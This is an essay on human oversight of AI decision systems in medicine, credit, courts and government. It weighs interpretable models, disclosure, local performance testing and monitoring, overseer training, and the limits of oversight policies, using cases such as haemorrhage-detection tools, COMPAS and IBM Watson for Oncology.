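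According to Rudin, simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of previous offences. She calls the usual objection, that transparency makes decisions about patients or borrowers less accurate, a myth. Her standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues built a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge or a defendant can see that the rule treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object. Rudin expects such results because, for many datasets, a large number of different models predict almost equally well,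 and some of them are likely to be simple.

The accuracy gap is more serious for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. In recruitment, the most readable method counts and weights the words that a CV shares with the job description. Punzi and colleagues note that this method captures meaning poorly, so an applicant who "ran a team" may get no credit for "leadership". They also note that most research has moved to methods that are harder to audit. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of known examples, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on tasks such as identifying bird species. A radiologist could follow such a comparison but would still have to trust the network's measure of similarity.

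Rudin is probably right about credit scores and court forms, and a bank that uses an opaque model for credit scoring should have to show what it gains by doing so. Her advice is harder to follow for the haemorrhage tool, because few patients would choose an interpretable version if it missed noticeably more bleeds.

### Explanation as a substitute for disclosure

Shapley values and counterfactuals are accounts that someone gives of a system. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that the debate about AI has come to treat such accounts as transparency itself. They distinguish between disclosure, where outsiders see the documents, data or model, and communication, where the holder of the information describes it to them. With communication, the party under scrutiny decides what the public learns. They compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted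 giving access to raw information and presented transparency as explaining its decisions in an understandable way.

AI providers often explain a model by building a second, simpler one that imitates it, sometimes with different input features. Outsiders cannot check how well the imitation fits while the original stays closed. The bank that chooses between two correct counterfactuals has the same freedom to shape its explanation. Busuioc and colleagues argue that this makes explanation attractive to providers, because they can appear open while keeping the model secret.

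They found the same tendency in the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which let a provider meet its duties with instructions and summary statistics while revealing little about the system's inner workings. They also mentioned the criticism that the draft gave affected people no right to information about a system. The final Act only partly answers this criticism, because Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right only to an explanation from the deployer.

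Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosure helps even though hardly anyone can read a neural network with millions of parameters, because journalists, regulators and researchers can examine it on behalf of everyone else and raise the alarm. They point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who challenged the results were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. The EDPS describes a similar obstacle in the UK in 2020, when the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

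The argument is convincing for this kind of public scrutiny, but less so for the individual overseer, who works under time pressure and needs somebody to select the information for her. A radiologist with full access to the haemorrhage tool's parameters would have no better cue than before. Explanation and disclosure have different users, and the danger that Busuioc and colleagues identify arises when a provider offers explanation to people who need disclosure.

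### Trade secrets, gaming and security

Providers have reasons to refuse disclosure. A competitor could copy a published model, which would reduce the reward for developing it. Training data may contain personal information. Joshua Kroll and co-authors, whom Busuioc and colleagues quote, write that access to source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a system to account. They also write that it can allow "tax cheats or terrorists" to game the systems meant to catch them.

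Rudin disputes that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy. If a credit score rests on sound criteria, a person who "games" it by paying off an overdraft has become a better borrower, which is what the bank wanted. People cannot change other features, such as their past record. On this view, secrecy protects bad design, because a system is easy to game mainly when it relies on poor stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure, such as water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud.

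That works well for credit but less well for security screening. A smuggler who learns which routes and payment methods attract attention can switch to others and keep smuggling. Attackers with full access to an image classifier can also search for small changes to a picture that produce a wrong answer. The UK's policy on the ATRS makes some allowance for such risks by prescribing steps for handling sensitive information. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the balance between openness and cyber security as a subject of continuing research.

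These objections apply mostly to code, model parameters and training data. They are much weaker against disclosing error rates by group, known limits and logs of the overseer's own cases, which is the information that helps her most. Authorities sometimes withhold more general documents too. In September 2026 two campaign groups appealed against the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to release its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026). PEER is one of the two groups, so this is one side's account. But an impact assessment normally describes a tool's purpose and risks, and an agency should find it easier to black out a few sensitive passages than to justify withholding the whole document.

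Busuioc and colleagues are wary of confidential access for regulators and auditors, an obvious compromise that protects trade secrets and still lets somebody examine the system. Confidentiality shuts out the journalists and academics who have raised many of the alarms so far, and nobody outside can check a regulator's report that it found nothing wrong.

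## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

An overseer may not need to understand how a system works if she has good evidence of how often and in which cases it goes wrong. On this view, the radiologist in charge of the haemorrhage tool should know how many bleeds it misses at her own hospital, which patients it serves worst, and when not to use it. How it arrives at its outputs matters much less. Two influential arguments for this view come from medicine.

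### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London argued that critics hold AI to a standard that medicine does not meet. The demand for explanations suits structural engineering, where engineers can calculate from known loads and materials why a bridge will stand. Doctors know much less about causes. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and after half a century of treating patients with lithium they still do not know why it stabilises mood. A doctor's judgement about a single patient can be just as opaque, because it rests on associations she cannot fully explain.

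Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the control group. London concludes that a less accurate AI model leads to more deaths even if people can understand it, and he calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice".

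London also reinterprets the pneumonia case, in which a readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. He points out that this prediction was correct under the care hospitals gave at the time. Using the model to decide who could go home would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that decision. He would therefore allow a system only for the decisions on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

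London is right about the nature of the error, but patients could die in the trial needed to find it. An ordinary accuracy test misses the error, so only a trial in which the model influences which patients are sent home would expose it. A doctor who reads the rule can object before the trial. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins.

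They also doubt the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator must know enough about the machine to control its failures. AI tools are more like these machines than like aspirin, and they can lose accuracy when the input data changes.

### Why an explanation cannot vouch for one output

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, with Oakden-Rayner and Beam, argued that current explanation methods can help people study a model across many cases but cannot show a doctor whether to trust a particular output. Suppose the haemorrhage tool reports a bleed and highlights an area near the skull. The radiologist sees a bright patch there and assumes the tool reacted to blood. But it may have reacted to a calcium deposit in the same place, and the highlighting would look identical. She has to rely on her own intuition to decide what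 the tool detected. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call what such explanations produce "ersatz understanding".

Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing, whereas entries in a health record have a clear meaning. If a tool bases its warning on a patient's weight and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds. This is a fair limit on the argument, but the doctor, like the loan officer with her Shapley values, would still need the tool's past results on similar patients to know whether its estimate is right.

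Ghassemi still supports some transparency. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk she gave in 2020, she wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. She would reserve explanations for audits, where specialists look for flaws and biases in the model as a whole.

### Testing where the system will be used

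A vendor's accuracy figures may not hold at the hospital that buys the tool. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports error counts for three haemorrhage tools over more than 15 months of routine use. These counts give the following rates.

| Tool | Bleeds missed | False alarms on scans without a bleed | "Bleed" outputs that were wrong | "No bleed" outputs that were wrong |
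|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 15 of 580 (2.6%) | 153 of 622 (25%) | 21% | 3.1% |
| AI-2 | 11 of 238 (4.6%) | 80 of 906 (8.8%) | 26% | 1.3% |
| AI-3 | 19 of 283 (6.7%) | 60 of 788 (7.6%) | 19% | 2.5% |

Nearly half of the scans that AI-1 analysed contained a bleed, and 21% of its "bleed" outputs were wrong. In a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, the same tool would find about 49 of them and raise about 234 false alarms, so 83% of its "bleed" outputs would be wrong. A radiologist there who relied on the 21% figure would trust the tool's alarms far too much.

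Equipment also affects performance. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes a test of a commercial tool on a model of a patient's head with three aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries. Across different scanner settings, the tool marked one aneurysm 93% of the time and another only 2.4% of the time. Its results became inconsistent at low radiation doses, even though neuroradiologists could still see all three aneurysms. A test on one model head cannot establish general error rates, but a hospital could use such findings to set rules, such as barring staff from relying on the tool for low-dose scans or for aneurysms in the artery where it rarely marked one.

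A local test should also include ordinary cases, in the proportions seen in everyday practice. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial tool on every plain head CT that an emergency department in Geneva took for suspected bleeding over three months. The residents on call read the same scans, and a senior radiologist checked their readings. Because the researchers included all consecutive scans, they could not favour easy ones.

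### How the Montreal Heart Institute does it

Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a full procedure of this kind. They built the platform, which six Canadian hospitals have installed. At the Montreal Heart Institute it runs models that analyse angiograms, X-ray films of the heart's arteries. The procedure has five steps:

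1. Each model gets a label with its intended use, eligible patients, accuracy overall and by patient group, known failures and the date of its last check. Without a label, clinicians never see the model's results.
2. The model must reproduce its original results on ten benchmark exams. The team introduced this step after different versions of a software library produced different outputs.
3. The model runs in "silent mode": it analyses current patients, but no clinician sees the output.
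4. After release, clinicians can rate each output and give a reason if they disagree, while the platform logs inputs, outputs and the model version.
5. If monitoring reveals too large a gap between patient groups, the model goes back to silent mode for testing. If the problem persists, the hospital withdraws that version.

The platform also enforces some limits itself. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, it blocked 92 of 607 runs because the studies contained no suitable images. It shows a reason when a model doesn't run.

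One of the models, DeepRV, estimates whether the right side of the heart pumps properly. Its reports of normal function are right 95.8% of the time, but its reports of poor function are right only 27.7% of the time, so Kadoury and colleagues consider it suitable for ruling out a problem but not for confirming one. In patients whose heart attack began in the right coronary artery, it performs barely better than chance. A cardiologist could learn none of this from an explanation of a single output. The team also tested cardiologists working with the model, the measurement missing from the AI Act's articles on oversight, and found that their accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6%.

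The monitoring after release is weaker than the testing before it. Over 13 weeks, clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports. They approved of 78.1% of those, but Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measure of accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases. The researchers also have not measured whether patients end up healthier.

### IBM Watson for Oncology

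IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was introduced in hospitals with much less evidence to support it. In July 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides, which Healthcare Dive dates to June and July 2017. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, IBM's own specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the slides, this was largely because of how IBM's engineers and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had trained Watson. They had used a small number of invented cases, and Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* adds that they relied on the recommendations of a few specialists. Gizmodo Australia reports a complaint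 from a doctor at a Florida hospital that the hospital could not use the product for most cases.

In a statement quoted by Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that the bad recommendations came from system testing, not from the care of real patients. It added that the tool was meant to supplement the doctor's judgement, not replace it. IBM rejected the report as inaccurate and out of date. Fortune (2018) notes that no patients were harmed and that 230 hospitals were using IBM's cancer and genomics products.

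Relying on doctors to judge the tool's recommendations is a poor substitute for testing it. A leading specialist would probably notice a dangerous recommendation but has little need for the tool. A doctor without a specialist colleague has the most to gain from it and is the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Customers did catch some errors, but nobody could say how many they had missed. Even a test comparing Watson with the doctors who trained it would have measured only how well it copied them.

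### Which output is wrong?

One objection to relying on test results is that the radiologist decides about one scan at a time. Even if she knows that the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, she doesn't know whether the scan she is reading is one of them.

Detailed results can show which outputs are more likely to be wrong. With AI-2 in the table above, a "bleed" output is about 20 times as likely to be wrong as a "no bleed" output. A hospital can also add a signal of how reliable the output is in each case, without examining how the tool works internally. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five other models to detect bleeds and compared them with a commercial tool on 2,919 head scans.

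| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement among the six models marked 77% of the tool's errors. Reversing every disputed output would do harm, because it would correct 454 errors and introduce 848, but the disagreement would show a radiologist which scans deserve a second look. In the other 138 errors, all six models were wrong, mostly on very subtle bleeds or on features that closely resemble blood. These are also hard for people, so the signal is missing in some of the cases where the radiologist most needs it.

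Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report further limits in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. The check performed differently across gender, age and racial groups, and each new task needs its own labelled training data. Where bleeds are rare, warnings about "no bleed" outputs often cause more trouble than they prevent. Still, the method partly answers the objection with evidence about reliability, without explaining the tool's reasoning.

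### When conditions change after testing

A tool's performance can change after testing, as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and update their software. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, from several fields, became less accurate over time, though it warns against applying this figure to medical tools in general. It recommends that hospitals set thresholds in advance for investigating a tool and for suspending it.

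Such thresholds are useful only if someone acts on them. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which specify what staff measure, when they review it, who must respond and how. Staff monitor whether a system runs properly, remains accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians.

Even good monitoring can be slow. Suppose a hospital sees 20 bleeds a month, and the haemorrhage tool's miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The expected number of misses rises from one a month to two, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If the hospital investigates whenever there are at least three misses in a month, it will investigate about once every 13 months when nothing has changed, and it will fail to investigate in two months out of three after the rate has doubled. For a group that accounts for two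 bleeds a month, detecting the change reliably could take years. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore call for formal statistical tests that need few confirmed diagnoses, in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Hospitals can also monitor the tool's inputs, since a change in the scans may show up long before anyone has counted the missed bleeds.

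Many organisations do not monitor their AI. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost of monitoring are a problem for hospitals with few resources. Requiring vendors to build monitoring into their products, as Fang and colleagues suggest, would help these hospitals most.

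### Reasons for the people affected

Someone refused a loan can do little with the fact that the bank's model is right 92% of the time. She wants to know what counted against her so that she can dispute it. London would reply that, in medicine, restricting systems to tested uses already protects people from arbitrary treatment. Most patients also care more about a correct diagnosis than about the reasoning behind it, and a doctor can often confirm the result with another test. But Cinà and colleagues fear that care will become dehumanised if clinicians merely carry out recommendations that have proved effective. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions.

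London's argument is much weaker outside medicine. He tolerates opacity because doctors often don't know the causes of disease, but officials do know the legal conditions for a childcare benefit. A prediction that a family will probably commit fraud is not one of those conditions, however accurate it is. Families in this position are owed reasons as a matter of fairness, but this does not show that overseers who are given reasons will catch more errors.

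### Performance data as a form of transparency

Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations cannot replace rigorous evaluation, and Ghassemi wants doctors to know where a model is likely to fail. Both sides therefore want vendors and hospitals to disclose test results. This disclosure is also a form of transparency, and Article 13 of the AI Act already requires it of vendors.

It is still disputed whether an explanation of a single output adds anything once the overseer has these figures. She also needs some skill to use the figures. A cardiologist who hears only that DeepRV is "accurate" may treat an alarm that is usually false as a diagnosis. Kadoury and colleagues found that clinicians need training in a model's purpose and limits before they can give meaningful feedback on it.

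## The view that trained overseers matter most

An overseer with good information can still make bad decisions if they don't know how to use it. Suppose again that the vendor of the haemorrhage tool marks 100 of 1,000 outputs as low-confidence, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. Four radiologists see the same marks and use them differently.

| What the radiologist does | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors left |
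|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the marks and reviews everything, with 60% hits and 10% false alarms | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Thinks a mark means "wrong" and reverses all 100 marked outputs | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Reviews only the marked outputs, with 60% hits and 10% false alarms | 24 | 6 | 32 |
| Reviews only the marked outputs, with 80% hits and 5% false alarms | 32 | 3 | 21 |

The tool alone makes 50 errors, so the first two radiologists add more errors than they correct. The vendor gave all four the same information, and their results differ only because of what they know and can do. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the general claim that AI literacy "turns transparency into understanding" and that regular, practical training keeps oversight from becoming symbolic.

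Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, shows how a lack of skill can contribute to an accident. According to the EDPS, ice on the speed sensors briefly interrupted the airspeed data and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, and they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The EDPS attributes this partly to a poor understanding of the automatic systems and too little training in flying without them. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, who lacked a few facts that Boeing could have put in the manual, the Air France pilots needed practice.

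### The three steps of monitoring

Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three steps. A cue that something is wrong must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Lack of skill can cause failure at each step.

The availability of cues can depend on what the overseer knows, as well as on the vendor and the IT department. Suppose the haemorrhage tool is less reliable for patients who have had brain surgery, and the only note of the surgery is in the health record, which opens in a different program from the scan. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when cues are scattered across systems in this way. Better software could put the note beside the image, but until then, only a radiologist who knows that surgery affects the tool's reliability has a reason to look for the note.

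Overseers can also miss a cue that is on the screen. Sometimes a technical fault stops a scan from reaching the tool. If the viewer shows no flag, the scan looks much like one the tool has analysed and found clear. The only cue may be that the line "analysis complete" is missing, and a radiologist will probably overlook this unless somebody has shown her what to look for. Cluttered screens, lack of time and low motivation make such cues even easier to miss.

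Finally, she may notice the cue and misread it. Dense bone can produce streaks on a CT scan, an effect called beam hardening. Gaube and colleagues list this among the conditions in which such tools perform poorly. Suppose the tool reports a bleed among these streaks with 95% confidence. An untrained overseer may see the streaks but decide that the high score outweighs them. If she knew that the tool's high scores are often wrong when streaks are present, she would give this one much less weight. Gaube and colleagues suggest feedback on past cases as one way to improve this judgement.

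The steps limit each other. Let $A$ be the share of wrong outputs for which a cue is available, $N$ the share of those cues that the overseer notices, and $I$ the share of noticed cues that she interprets correctly. If she never catches an error by luck, her hit rate is

$$H = A \cdot N \cdot I.$$

With $A$ at 90%, $N$ at 80% and $I$ at 75%, she catches 54% of the errors. Making a cue available for every error would raise this to 60%. Training that raised $N$ and $I$ to 95% each would raise it to 81%, with no new information. The figures are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out false alarms, but it does show that the case for training is strongest when most of the cues are already available and overseers fail to use them.

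### What an overseer must be able to do

For the radiologists who oversee a haemorrhage tool, Gaube and colleagues ask for expertise in reading head scans, knowledge of the tool's purpose and limits, and the ability to recognise its failures and combine its outputs with other facts about the patient under time pressure. Together with the abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act, this comes down to six skills:

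1. Judge the task without the machine. The radiologist reads an unflagged scan herself and finds a thin layer of blood. If she couldn't do this, she could only decide how far to believe the tool.
2. Know the system's limits and typical errors. Some people with diabetes use a pump that adjusts their insulin automatically, based on a glucose sensor. Pressure on the sensor can make the reading too low, for example when a child sleeps on it. A parent who knows this checks a drop of blood before treating the child for low blood sugar.
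3. Read probabilities and uncertainty. The tool gives a scan a 12% probability of a bleed and labels it "no bleed". If the tool is well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 such scans do contain a bleed, so the label is no reason to skip the scan.
4. Notice one's own automation bias. The radiologist realises late in her shift that she has been spending two minutes on flagged scans and 20 seconds on the others, and she goes back over the last ten.
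5. Carry out an override. She corrects the report that the tool has drafted, moves the scan to the top of the queue and phones the neurosurgeon. If she only corrected the report, the patient might still wait for hours.
6. Escalate a pattern of errors. She sees that three of the bleeds the tool missed this month were in patients who had had surgery, and she tells the clinical lead, who can restrict the tool's use.

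The fourth skill is probably the hardest, because people don't notice the checks they have failed to make. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision is rarely enough to show that someone was biased. They suggest that experts in a legal case could examine the times of many decisions for signs of poor attention. An overseer could use the same records to check her own attention.

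Overriding an AI's output takes some confidence as well as technical skill. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a suspicious output pass because she can't explain what is wrong with it. They also mention people who override outputs to feel needed. Training can prepare an overseer for both temptations, for instance by teaching her to ask for a second reading when she has doubts but no proof.

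### The training that the EDPS recommends

Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have used a tool called EPV-R, which estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers often had too little training to interpret its scores and did not know how much weight to give them. Some followed the scores uncritically. The EDPS recommends that organisations teach overseers at least the following:

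- how the system works in general, and what it can and cannot do;
- a sample of cases in which it failed, and how to respond to the most common failures;
- the procedure for approving or rejecting an output, including any reasons they must give;
- the tools for taking back control or correcting the system;
- the purpose of their work, including which kind of error to watch for most closely;
- where no objectively right answer exists, criteria for a good decision, for example on whether a comment is toxic.

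Organisations should also adapt the training to people's expertise and experience.

A system's purpose affects how readily an overseer should override it. In the EDPS's examples, a bank annoys a customer if it wrongly flags a payment as fraud, while a patient may die if a hospital misses her breast cancer. An overseer at the hospital should therefore accept many more false alarms than one at the bank, even if both are equally good at recognising errors.

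Practice on failures is the most distinctive item in the training. The EDPS cites research on process control (supervising industrial plants) in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias. This makes sense, because people learn more from being misled by a tool than from reading in a manual that it can be wrong. Trials can show how large the effect is and whether it lasts.

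A hospital could prepare such an exercise from 40 old scans with confirmed diagnoses, including 10 that the tool got wrong. The trainee writes down her own reading, sees the tool's output, makes a final decision and then learns the diagnosis. If her first reading was right and her final decision was wrong, the tool misled her. The EDPS suggests recording the person's judgement first in real work too, where time allows, because this makes automation bias easier to detect. The 30 correct outputs matter as much as the 10 errors, since they show when she overrides the tool even though it is right. She also has to learn that the real tool is wrong in 5% of cases, rather than the 25% in the exercise, or she may override it far too often.

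### AI literacy is not enough

A general course on AI teaches few of the six oversight skills. *A Roles-based Competency Framework for Integrating Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Engineering Courses* (2024) cites a literature review that found six components of AI literacy: recognising AI, understanding its basic concepts, using it, evaluating its outputs critically, creating it, and dealing with it ethically. None of these is specific to a particular system. The parent who checks the glucose sensor might do badly on most of them and still oversee the pump competently.

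Some researchers define AI literacy in a way that brings it closer to the skills overseers need. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) quotes Strauß's definition of "critical AI literacy", which includes understanding whether a system suits the setting in which people use it. Strauß considers this necessary to combat automation bias. But an overseer can have this understanding and still not know which errors to expect from the system she oversees.

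A questionnaire can measure much of AI literacy, but only cases with known answers can measure oversight competence. That competence can go out of date as soon as the vendor releases a version that makes different mistakes, so a hospital should retest its radiologists after a major update. Literacy carries over from one system to the next. It is still a useful start, because a radiologist who knows that accuracy depends on the training data will think to ask which patients that data included.

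### Domain experts or specialists in AI failures

An organisation can choose domain experts, who know the task, or people it has trained specifically to detect AI failures. The AI Act allows various arrangements. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that overseers can be employees who use the system in their work or people from outside the organisation.

Domain experts can often judge an output on its merits, but they have learned to spot the mistakes people make, and machines may make different ones. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers. Many participants checked every answer themselves, which would leave less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this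 ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they used the system's known strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or concentrated on borderline cases. Accounts from twelve people cannot establish which method catches more errors, but they suggest that experts who get no training in oversight may simply redo the task themselves without enough time to do it properly.

Experience doesn't protect people from automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, whatever their level of experience. This fits the analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who expect domain expertise to help with knowledge and the power to act, but not with self-control or intentions.

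Specialists in AI failures have the opposite weakness. They may know exactly when the haemorrhage tool tends to fail and still be unable to recognise a bleed. Their strength is spotting patterns across many cases. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound can cause transcription errors that lower applicants' scores, especially for people whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager can watch one recording and ignore an unreliable score. A technician monitors scores across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether a difference is unfair.

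Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a case in which people in these roles would need each other. A company invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the vendor's fairness limit of 80%. A technician should point out that inviting one more woman would bring the ratio to 100%, so the ratio is weak evidence of unfairness. The compliance officer has to apply non-discrimination law, because the vendor's limit doesn't determine whether the selection is legal. The hiring manager can check whether one of the women was rejected because of a bad transcript. Few people could do all three jobs well. However, Gaube and colleagues found that designating two overseers in hiring created a risk that neither would feel responsible.

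The best overseer for the haemorrhage tool is probably a radiologist trained in that tool's errors, supported by a specialist who studies the logs. Specialists matter more in tasks where even an expert can't tell whether a single output is right, such as predicting how well an applicant will do the job.

### What skill cannot replace

The formula for the hit rate also implies a limit on what training can achieve. If a cue is available for only 40% of the errors, even a perfectly skilled overseer catches at most 40%. The Lion Air pilots, for example, could not have known about MCAS, however skilled they were.

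Training can't easily make up for a lack of time or authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Better training would have helped advisers recognise wrong categories, but it would not have allowed them to correct those errors in offices that prohibited overrides.

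Even the Air France crash doesn't clearly show that trained overseers matter most. The EDPS quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who argues that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, as these pilots had to. Training can improve their chances, but a system that hands over control only in a crisis still relies on people for something they do badly.

Supporters of training can answer that skilled overseers are the first to notice what information is missing. After just one session, participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues asked for a clear description of their role and more insight into the system's abilities. A radiologist who knows which cues she needs can likewise tell the hospital that the surgery note should appear beside the scan. This is a good answer where the employer wants oversight to work, but it is weak for the Polish offices, where managers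 had already decided against overrides.

### Training and blame

A demand for training can also shift blame from the company that built a faulty system to the person who failed to catch its errors. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will treat their duty to make overseers aware of automation bias as a duty only to notify them. The vendor of the haemorrhage tool might add a paragraph about the bias to the instructions, and the hospital might show a short video. If a tired radiologist then missed a bleed, both could reply that she knew about the problem, even though the vendor designed the screen and the hospital set her workload, and both affect the bias.

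Vendors may even benefit if overseers become too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the AI Act could encourage vendors to design systems that people override too often, since the Act mentions only the error of relying on AI too much. The hospital and its patients would then suffer when radiologists reject correct outputs.

The EDPS recommends training but also warns against making scapegoats of overseers. It addresses its training advice to organisations and says that individual operators are not solely responsible for the conditions of effective oversight. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a vendor's measures must actually make overseers aware of automation bias, not just inform them about it. On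 this reading, a radiologist's lack of proper training counts against the vendor or the hospital.

This reply is convincing in principle but difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on experts who review the working conditions. Records of hit rates, false-alarm rates and time per case would give those experts firmer evidence. If one trained radiologist repeatedly misses a kind of error that most others catch, she may need more training, but if nearly all of them miss it, the hospital and the vendor have to change the system or the working conditions.

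## The view that individual overseers are the wrong safeguard to rely on

Overseers rarely choose the system they watch, the number of cases they handle or the rules for overriding it. An organisation that relies on them may therefore be relying on the people with the least power to fix problems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes this argument about governments. Green surveyed 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on disputed risk scores in the United States. They take three approaches to human oversight.

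| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human signature is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | Risk scores that US judges may override | People often override the wrong outputs |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on face recognition | None of the documents defines it, and its usual ingredients are unreliable |

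Many laws of the first kind also let people request a human review afterwards. This right helps only those who know about it and can wait for the result.

Green's evidence on discretion shows people erring both when they defer to algorithms and when they override them. Police officers in London thought that a live face recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Documents that ask for "meaningful" involvement usually call for overseers who are free to disagree with the algorithm, who understand it and who weigh all the other evidence. Judges are already free to disagree, and Green cites experiments that make him doubt the other two requirements.

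He also sees a reason to expect overseers to fail. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that such judging is harder than the original job.

Green mentions one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. His claim that people cannot do what these policies require is therefore too strong as a general rule. Most of his argument still holds if he claims only that nobody should assume oversight works in a particular office until someone has tested it there.

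### A false sense of security

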